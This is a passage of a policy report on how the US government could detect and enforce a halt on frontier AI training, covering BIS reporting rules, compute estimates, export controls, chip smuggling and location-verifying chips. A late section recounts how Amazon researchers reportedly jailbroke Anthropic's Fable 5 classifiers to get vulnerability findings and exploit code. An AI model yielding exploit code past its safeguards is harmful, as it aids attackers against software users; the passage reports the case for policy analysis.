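In September 2024 BIS proposed replacing the one-time survey with a permanent reporting system (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, Federal Register, 2024). Companies above either threshold would email BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October with their plans for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have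 to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing.

The reports would not have taken companies much time. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

An official trying to enforce a halt would first want to know where the large clusters are. The order required the location of every large cluster, but oddly, BIS did not list location among the subjects it promised to ask about. The list was only a minimum, so BIS could have asked about it too.

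BIS took comments on its proposed reporting rule until 11 October 2024. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. BIS does not appear to have finalised it before 20 January 2025, when Trump revoked the order behind it. Commerce may still have the companies' answers from 2024, but they describe models and clusters that the industry has long since surpassed.

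### A month on 100,000 chips

How much warning a quarterly report would give depends on how long a training run takes. The Nvidia H100, a standard chip for AI training when Biden signed the order, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose that a cluster of 100,000 H100s achieves 40% of its peak:

- Peak speed: 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations per second
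- Actual speed: 0.4 × 10^20 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second
- Time to reach 10^26 operations: 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A computing cluster at the reporting threshold could complete a reportable training run in about a month. A cluster of 30,000 chips, which is below that threshold, would take a little over three months. In that case, officials would have to learn of the run from the developer's report on the model.

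Suppose the run on 100,000 chips starts on 1 May. If the company had planned the run by 15 April, it would appear in the notice due that day, about two weeks before the start. But the notice would only identify the activity. Even if BIS sent its questions at once, the company could take until 15 May to answer, when the run would be half finished. If the answers were incomplete, the company would get up to 14 more days to correct them, and by then the run would be nearly over.

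If the company instead decided on 20 April to do the run, its first notice would be due on 15 July, more than six weeks after the run ended.

Developers probably plan most of their largest runs months in advance, so the six-month look-ahead should catch most of them. It would work less well for a run that a developer starts at short notice on a cluster it already has. Faster clusters make this worse, since one ten times as fast would finish the same run in about three days.

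BIS would also have depended on companies to report honestly. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) proposed a registry of chips and a confidential channel for employees. The registry would let officials compare a company's report with the hardware it owns. The channel would help because a large training run involves many people, and a company hiding one would have to trust all of them to keep quiet.

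### Why a fixed threshold weakens

In 2024, BIS said that all or virtually all models in use fell below the 10^26 threshold. If the compute used to train top models kept growing about 4.5-fold per year, as it had until then, it would have grown roughly 20-fold in two years. A reporting threshold of 10^26 would then cover many models well behind the frontier. That would be a nuisance for officials, but they could raise the threshold.

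The opposite problem, that the threshold can miss dangerous models, is more serious. Suppose better algorithms each year halve the compute needed for a given ability. A model that needed 10^26 operations in 2024 would need 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026, which the same 100,000 chips could deliver in about a week. A year later it would take less than four days. Neither run would have to be reported, although the model would be as dangerous as the one the threshold was meant to catch.

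Officials would therefore need to keep raising the threshold to track the most advanced models. A halt aimed at a particular danger would require them to keep lowering it, which would bring in more companies every year.

Training after the main run, known as post-training, creates another reporting problem. Biden's order counted the computing power used to train a model, whereas BIS proposed to count each training run. BIS's definition of training includes post-training, but a developer could argue that post-training is a separate run. For example, a main run of 7 × 10^25 operations and post-training of 4 × 10^25 total 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the order's threshold, but if they counted as separate runs, neither would be reportable under BIS's proposal. This looks like a drafting mistake, and BIS could have fixed it by counting all the computing power used to train a model.

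Even then, a company could download another developer's open weights and train them further. The company may not know how much compute the original developer used. A developer can also get better results from a finished model, without more training, by using more compute on each question.

### The survey power behind the duty

The reporting duty rested on section 705 of the Defense Production Act (DPA). Section 705 lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, and inspect records and premises, as far as he considers this necessary to administer the Act. It specifically covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents have delegated the power to Commerce, where BIS mostly uses it to survey particular industries.

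BIS argued that AI fits this purpose because makers of aircraft, missile launchers and radar already use AI models. It said the government therefore needs to know which companies can build such models and whether the models are reliable and secure enough for military use. The government also needs to prepare for enemies who might use them, BIS said.

Mehra (2025) disagrees in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center. She accepts that Biden plausibly drew his authority from this section, but argues that the Act exists to secure supplies of tangible goods in a crisis and that Biden used it to regulate a speculative future threat. She expects courts to be sceptical, given their renewed interest in the separation of powers.

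LawAI considers the public objections legally dubious in its memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. One objection was that the Act is about production, not restriction. That would be a good argument against using section 705 to stop a training run, but not against using it to require reports, since reporting a run doesn't restrict it.

LawAI does find two unusual features in Biden's reporting requirement. BIS's earlier surveys, including its last survey of the American AI industry in 1994, each covered a single point in time, while Biden required reports indefinitely. The first President Bush also objected in 1992 to collecting such data from companies in peacetime, though his remark has no legal force. Critics said a lawsuit was possible, but LawAI knew of none, so the argument remained untested.

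In May 2026, when the White House was considering mandatory reviews of new models, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the DPA was a poor basis for them. Ball and Frazier call the title that contains section 705 a "potpourri" of provisions for administering the Act. They argue that section 705's information power exists to find weak points in supply chains.

They mainly object to a duty to hand over a model for testing, and they seem right about that. But a list of clusters and planned runs is much closer to what BIS has always collected. A one-time survey would probably survive in court, and a permanent reporting system might. The legal risk would grow if a President announced that the reports were for enforcing a halt, because opponents could then argue that the survey had nothing to do with supporting the defence industry.

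The penalties are also modest. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is $10,000, and a bill before Congress would raise it to $100,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Assuming $2 an hour per H100, the 29-day run in the example costs about $140 million. The current Act also allows up to a year in prison for a wilful refusal, which executives would surely take more seriously.

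### How quickly a President could restore it

A future President could restore the duty by executive order, as long as Congress keeps the DPA in force. The President might not need an order, because the delegation to Commerce comes from a 2012 order that Trump's revocation left in place, and BIS had planned to use a standing approval that covers its industrial surveys. BIS still runs such surveys. In November 2026 it was preparing one of about 500 manufacturers that use or might use 3D printing, according to Newsroom America, citing the Department of War. A survey of 15 AI companies would be a much smaller job.

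Officials took 88 days to issue the first survey in 2024. A second could be faster because they would only have to update the old questions. If that took two weeks and companies had 30 days to answer, officials might have initial data in about six weeks. In an emergency, they could send subpoenas with much shorter deadlines, which companies could challenge in court.

A permanent rule would take much longer. Biden's officials needed more than ten months to publish a proposal and had not finalized it two months later. A new administration could start from their draft but would probably have to take comments again, so a year is a reasonable guess. The law lets agencies skip the comment period for good cause, but doing so would give a company another reason to sue.

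The government would also need people to read the answers. The 2024 proposal would have produced at most a few dozen notices a year, which a small team could manage. But the team would have to understand training well enough to notice when an answer makes no sense, and the government has few people who do.

### Other ways to find a training run

Without the reporting duty, officials have to piece together information that other people collect for other reasons:

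| Source | Who holds the data | Would it locate a run in time? |
|---|---|---|
| State disclosure laws | Developers' websites and state agencies | Rarely, because most disclosures follow training |
| Reports by chip exporters | BIS | Not inside the United States, where sales need no export licence |
| Electricity and permit records | Utilities, grid operators, state and local offices | They reveal the building early, but not the run |
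| Company filings | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | No, they mostly give totals for the whole company |
| Satellite images | Commercial operators and intelligence agencies | They reveal the building, but not the run |
| Intelligence | Intelligence agencies | Sometimes abroad, seldom at home |
| Voluntary disclosure | The Commerce Department's testing centre and the NSA | Yes, if the developer chooses to disclose early |

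California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's law, SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as BIS's proposal, but it also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which the proposal leaves out.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report on new models when they release them. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries are probably the most useful part of the law for federal officials, because they can cover models that developers never release. But the office has no duty to find out when a run begins, and federal officials would have to ask it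 for the summaries. California is still deciding how to implement the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the state's choices to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

New York's law makes developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, but an incident usually requires a model that already works. The state laws also may not last, since OpenAI and others want Congress to override them.

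Electricity use is harder to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, and perhaps twice that with cooling and other equipment. A developer has to arrange a supply of that size with a utility long before the chips arrive, and often needs permits for construction and backup generators. Satellite images can show the construction and the cooling equipment.

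None of this shows what the chips are doing. A data centre that answers customers' questions can look the same from above as one that trains a new model. It might be possible to tell them apart from a utility's meter readings, since thousands of chips in a training run tend to pause and restart together, which makes power demand jump. Federal officials would have to get those readings from the utility and find someone to interpret them.

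Officials will learn more from company filings as developers sell shares to the public. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially with the SEC for a public offering, and OpenAI was reportedly considering one, according to SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026). Such filings can reveal large contracts for chips and data centres, but they are written for investors, who care what a company spends on computing and have little reason to ask when a particular training run starts.

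The intelligence agencies would be better at detecting a secret project in another country than one in the United States. The law sharply limits how they can spy on Americans, and a company can legally train a model unless a halt is in force. The FBI could investigate suspected violations of a halt, but it would need evidence to start.

Several proposals would have companies tell the government more. A House bill introduced in June 2026 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). Officials would learn from this disclosure how far a feedback loop in AI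 research has gone, which they could never learn from a count of operations.

AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) claims that the administration made reporting AI security incidents mandatory on 9 October. AiSeek is a weak source, and its story mentions no penalties for companies that fail to report. Even a firm requirement would mostly produce reports about existing models.

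In an emergency, officials would probably do best to start with permits, power contracts and satellite images, which they could use to list nearly every American site large enough for a run like the one in the example. They could then use section 705 to subpoena the owners and their main customers to find out what was running there. This could take days rather than weeks if the companies cooperated. The method would be much less reliable for a run on 10,000 chips, which would need a tenth as much power as the example and could share a building with ordinary cloud computing.

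## Export controls on AI chips

BIS can stop a chip from leaving the United States, and it can often stop a Taiwanese factory from sending one to China. It has no comparable power over chips that American companies already run at home. Since most frontier developers are American, a President who relied on export controls alone would mostly halt AI development in other countries.

### One shipment, step by step

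Suppose an American server company sells 1,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips to a data centre in Malaysia. It first has to classify them under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the BIS rules on which items need a licence to be sent abroad or transferred to foreign persons. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16 = 15,840, well above the 4,800 at which the strictest category for data-centre chips begins.

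Next, the company works out whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on the destination, who owns the buyer, and what the buyer plans to do with the chips. A sale to a Canadian bank generally doesn't need one, but a sale to China or to the Canadian subsidiary of a Chinese company does. In November 2026, BIS added Malaysia to the destinations that require a licence, so these 1,000 chips need one unless the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

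BIS then screens the application against its watch lists. Officials from the Defense, Energy and State departments also help review it, according to *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, in which the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarizes a government audit. For most advanced chips bound for China, the reviewers start by presuming they will refuse the application.

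BIS can also check the buyer in person. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes two kinds of visit. A pre-licence check establishes whether the buyer is genuine. After delivery, an export control officer may visit the site to confirm that the goods are there and that the buyer is using them as promised. If the officer finds a violation or can't get in, BIS staff should put the buyer on a watch list or refer the case to investigators.

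The chips in the order might never enter the United States, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them for Nvidia and could ship them straight to Malaysia. BIS can still require a licence under its foreign direct product rule, which applies American law to a foreign-made chip if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced fab does. In December 2024 BIS extended its jurisdiction to more foreign-made items, in a package that also covered chipmaking equipment and the high-speed memory that AI chips need (Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024)).

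Compute Law Blog puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 per violation, but the statute also allows a fine of twice the value of the deal. At $35,000 per chip, the Malaysian order would be worth $35 million, so the fine could reach $70 million. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. These penalties are much heavier than those for ignoring a survey under the Defense Production Act.

### From quotas to deals

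BIS began restricting AI chips for China in October 2022. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement worldwide. Countries that were neither close allies nor under an arms embargo each got a quota of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A government that gave the US government certain assurances could double its quota.

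This policy came closer than any other American policy to capping computing power abroad, but the cap would have been loose for a halt, since a cluster of 50,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months.

BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, after protests from industry and American allies, it announced in a press release that it would not do so and would write a replacement. But an agency can't repeal a rule by press release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the announcement in a decision of 12 May 2026, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2026). The law firm Pillsbury concluded from the decision that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026.

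Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell AI chips to any company with its headquarters in China, wherever the chips were to be delivered. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section that BIS then declined to enforce, so exporters began asking whether it still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), published on 31 May 2026, a year after the press release, but let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they already had "until further notice". In a July letter, Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, quoted press reports that Beijing may have gained access to thousands of high-end chips through an oversight.

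Meanwhile, Trump was reopening part of the Chinese market. In April 2025 his administration required licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. It relented that summer, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a 25% share.

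BIS turned this into policy in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January. Officials now review applications to export chips from the United States to China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below a set limit. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its newer B200 doesn't because its TPP is about 36,000. The exporter must certify that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and an American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users in China and seven other places.

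The rule also caps total shipments of a product to China at half of what its maker has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s in the United States, it could sell 500,000 to China. That is ten times the Diffusion Rule's basic quota for a country that was not under an embargo.

Elsewhere, the administration has negotiated country by country. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) finds that these deals contain many of the conditions the Diffusion Rule would have imposed, such as security measures and checks on customers. However, officials can now vary or drop a condition for a particular buyer. Warren writes that BIS changed the status of the United Arab Emirates so that G42, an Emirati AI company, can get advanced chips without a licence.

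### The rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on 15 November 2026, at the height of a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of helping to move Nvidia's technology to China. The rule was "interim final", meaning it took effect on publication four days later, while BIS collected comments.

BIS's interim final rule on remote access mainly targets Chinese companies that rent American chips in another country instead of buying them. In opinions from 2009 and 2014, BIS had treated renting out computing power as outside its rules, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American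 arms embargo, including China. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that work together as one. At the H200's TPP, the limit is about 760 chips, so the data centre in Malaysia could rent three-quarters of its 1,000 chips to Chinese companies without exceeding it. In a year of continuous training, 760 such chips could do about 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's reporting threshold, so the limit looks low enough to block frontier training. It is less of an obstacle to running finished models, because a company could rent a few hundred chips in each of a dozen separate data centres.

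The licence requirement also applies after chips are delivered. If a data centre buys chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer, it needs a licence for the change. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get one. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers and videos for social media users. This exemption could be difficult to police, since much the same chips can run recommender systems and train AI models.

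The rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass them on. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS published no country-by-country evidence for this choice. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also threatens import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

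Buyers with American headquarters, or an American ultimate parent, are exempt in these five countries if whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips reports the transaction to BIS. These reports could become quite useful, because BIS would have a record of where American companies are building up computing power in Southeast Asia and Brazil, though it has none for Virginia or Texas.

A less noticed part of the November rule concerns chips that foreign companies design themselves. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which BIS issued in January, requires fabs and chip packagers to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption if the designer is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. A Chinese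 company therefore has fewer ways to get its own design made at an advanced fab abroad.

According to BIS's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule. That is a strange thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation, and it suggests that the White House had lost some confidence in BIS.

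### Money, staff and delays

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that his enforcement resources were "spread too thin". In his prepared testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he says officials have more cases and leads than they can handle and asks for a much bigger enforcement unit. The table combines his figures with totals for the whole bureau from Torres Trade Law.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Request for 2027 |
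|---|---|---|
| Whole BIS budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

Kessler has an obvious interest in a larger budget, but 25 people abroad is a tiny number for a system that covers the world. It is already an improvement on June 2025, when BIS had 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

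Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). The figures support him so far, since BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024 and more than its whole budget. But a few settlements account for most of the money. The three that Kessler lists, worth $383 million together, concerned chipmaking equipment, chip-design software, and microelectronics and car software. None concerned AI chips, for which he cites an indictment of three people accused of diverting servers through Southeast Asia in a scheme worth billions of dollars.

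Licensing has slowed. Warren reports in her letter that applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, and that BIS processed about 20% fewer applications than its average from 2019 to 2023. She also complains that since October 2025 BIS had added no one to its Entity List, the blacklist of foreign companies that need special permission to receive American goods. Warren is a determined critic of the administration, but her count of processed applications comes from BIS's own annual reports. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) also found departing staff and a growing backlog of licence applications, with delays that threatened Trump's plan to sell more chips abroad.

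Past funding increases have helped BIS only somewhat. GAO found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO also recommended that the Commerce Department start planning its workforce for the long term.

The inspector general's audit of physical checks is the most discouraging evidence. In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS made 174 post-shipment checks on about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or roughly one in 10,000. Most of those exports were probably harmless, so the ratio makes the coverage look worse than it is. BIS's handling of the checks is harder to excuse. Of the 642 it approved over five years, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and officers had never carried out 23 of them. Staff also failed to put 13 Chinese parties with bad results on the watch list, and managers learned of the problem from the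 auditors.

The 23 missed checks suggest that BIS would struggle to run a much larger inspection programme at short notice. Its case-tracking system can't alert officials when a check is overdue. The missed checks covered goods worth only $1.75 million, about the price of 50 high-end AI chips, so they don't point to a huge leak.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed case

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. The Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The upper end could fill several of that year's largest training clusters, while the lower end would hardly matter to a frontier developer. Evidence of particular leaks keeps appearing. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported on one in November.

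Megaspeed is the largest known case of a suspected export control violation. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) reports that the company has bought more than 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023 for $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion. EconoTimes is not a strong source, but its figures imply a believable price of about $34,000 per chip. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, which may be higher because it includes orders that Nvidia never delivered.

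The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and federal agents visited the company in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal case. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), no charges against either company were known as of 11 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China.

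Megaspeed may have broken no law, but a timeline like this one would be a problem if the system were used to enforce a halt. At least five months passed between the start of the investigation and the visit. A cluster of 136,000 chips as fast as the H100 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks, and a cluster half that size could have finished three such runs in those five months.

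### Chips that report where they are

Inspectors might not need to travel so much if chips could prove their own location. The simplest method uses the speed of light:

1. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server measures how long the reply took.

Light travels at most 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent no more than 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within 1,500 km of Singapore and can't be in mainland China. Smugglers could not fool the server by relaying messages, since a relay only adds delay. They would have to get the key out of the chip. A slow reply proves very little, because ordinary network congestion could also cause it.

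In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the readiness of chips that report their own location as Low. That rating may be too low for a simple version, since Nvidia announced later that year that it had built location software customers could choose to install. A version that resists a determined smuggler with a laboratory is much harder to build.

The Chip Security Act, which members of both houses introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location checks on advanced chips for export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a set of export control bills in April 2026, including some on advanced chips, but no location-check requirement appears to have become law. Location checks were also not among the main measures in BIS's November rule.

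Location checks would have helped establish whether Megaspeed's chips physically went to China, but they can't identify who is using a chip. If a Chinese developer rents processors in Malaysia, the checks will correctly show that the processors are in Malaysia.

### What BIS could do in a halt

Export controls can take effect much faster than the other powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to give notice and take comments before issuing a rule. The November rule became binding four days after its release, whereas Biden's officials spent more than a year on a reporting rule for AI developers without finishing it. A President who wanted to stop chip exports could have BIS restore a worldwide licence requirement within days.

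BIS might have enough staff to administer a near-total ban on AI chip exports. Sorting good buyers from bad ones takes engineers and inspectors, but refusing nearly everybody takes hardly any work. The burden would shift to enforcement agents, because a ban would raise the price of smuggled chips and so encourage smuggling.

Such a ban would stop foreign computing power from growing but would not reduce what already exists. Under the 2025 forecasts of tenfold growth in AI compute over two years, a country that lost access to new chips today would have a tenth of the expected amount by the end of 2028. This assumes that the country makes no chips of its own. China makes some, so it would fall behind more slowly, and its researchers would keep finding ways to do more with each chip.

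BIS could also slow chip production by restricting supplies and service to fabs. Advanced chipmaking depends on machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States, and on memory largely from South Korea. The machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the manufacturers' engineers, so cutting off service could hurt even a fab that already has all its equipment. This is probably the strongest way BIS could limit the world's supply of compute, and it would work much better with help from allied governments.

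The chip export controls give BIS little power over AI training inside the United States. The 2018 law lets BIS regulate exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that trains a model in Texas on chips it already owns does none of these. BIS can restrict what the company shares with its foreign employees and customers, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026, but that restriction applies to the model rather than the chips.

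BIS has one indirect way to limit the supply of new chips to American developers. Nvidia designs its chips in California and sends the designs to Taiwan for manufacture, and sending controlled technology abroad is an export. BIS could in principle require a licence for the design files and refuse to grant it, after which American developers would gradually run short of new chips too. This would be drastic, since hospitals and weather forecasters buy the same chips. A court might also doubt that an export law allows the government to cut off chip supplies to American companies. Refusing the licence would also not affect clusters that are already running.

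If a halt applied only inside the United States, American developers might move their training abroad. Under the November rule they could still send chips to their own data centres in Malaysia or Brazil without a licence, as long as someone filed the reports. BIS could remove this exemption as quickly as it created it. It could also extend the new restriction on data centres, which already depends on how the chips are used and continues after delivery. The restriction now applies when the user is Chinese, but BIS could rewrite it to apply when anyone, including an American company, trains a model above a given size on American chips abroad. This change would need little new drafting and would enforce part of a halt.

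### Bargaining with the controls

Critics of the chip deals argue that allies have less reason to follow US export controls once Washington starts trading them away. Allied governments have asked their own companies to give up Chinese sales because the United States told them the technology was dangerous. A Dutch or Japanese minister will find this harder to defend when Nvidia can sell H200s to China and the US Treasury takes a share. In November 2025, BIS also suspended for a year the Affiliates Rule, which would have extended the US blacklist to companies that listed firms partly own.

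But the allies also protested against the Diffusion Rule, which applied fixed formulas and involved much less bargaining. They seem to dislike losing access to chips whatever the reason. The country deals have produced some security conditions that foreign governments might not have accepted without an offer of chips. A fab in Taiwan that depends on American equipment has to obey the foreign direct product rule whether or not Taiwan's government thinks Washington is sincere.

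The critics are probably right about any enforcement that needs willing foreign help. BIS can't place officers in a foreign country without its consent, and it has 25 of them, so it depends heavily on local customs services and police to notice suspicious shipments. The November rule's threats might get some of that help from Malaysia or Thailand, but officials acting under threat have little reason to look very hard.

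In a halt, the US would be asking the Netherlands and Japan for far more than it does now: to stop selling their most profitable machines, perhaps for years, because of a danger that had not yet fully materialised. Their governments would want to know whether the next President, or the same one in exchange for concessions from Beijing, would let American companies start selling again. The quick US reversal on H20 chip exports gives them reason to fear that this could happen.

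## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

Export law covers software and technology as well as chips, and on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used it against two of Anthropic's AI models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. By the end of that evening, no customer anywhere could use either model.

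### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend software against attack. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block answers that could help a cyberattacker. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be unlikely to reach anything dangerous.

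Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a jailbreak, or a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the government.

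On Friday 12 June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with officials including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. At 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026). That night, Anthropic cut off all customers' access to both models but kept its older models online.

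### Whose fault was it?

Officials describe the letter as a last resort. One told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few weeks. Another told Politico that officials had begged the company for hours. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take the problem seriously and at first claimed that Amodei was unreachable at a wellness retreat. FOX's sources say the government had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test case for Trump's June order on frontier models. FOX also reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities.

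Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account. It describes a narrow jailbreak that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and the government had given only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The company also says that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A source close to the company told FOX that officials gave no details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that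 Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

On the technical question, Anthropic has the better case so far. It tested the Amazon technique's results on other models and found that every one could produce the same exploit, including its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, and the government has published no competing evaluation. More than 100 security experts also wrote to the administration that Anthropic's models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Ortutay, 2026, *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions*). Outsiders can't judge who was unreasonable on the phone. In both accounts, officials wanted Fable 5 offline and it was still running when the letter came.

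The reported findings of the government's own testers at CAISI make the order harder to understand. Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only during the negotiations. If it already held that view on 12 June, Lutnick acted against the judgment of the only people in his department whose job is to evaluate models.

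### The way back

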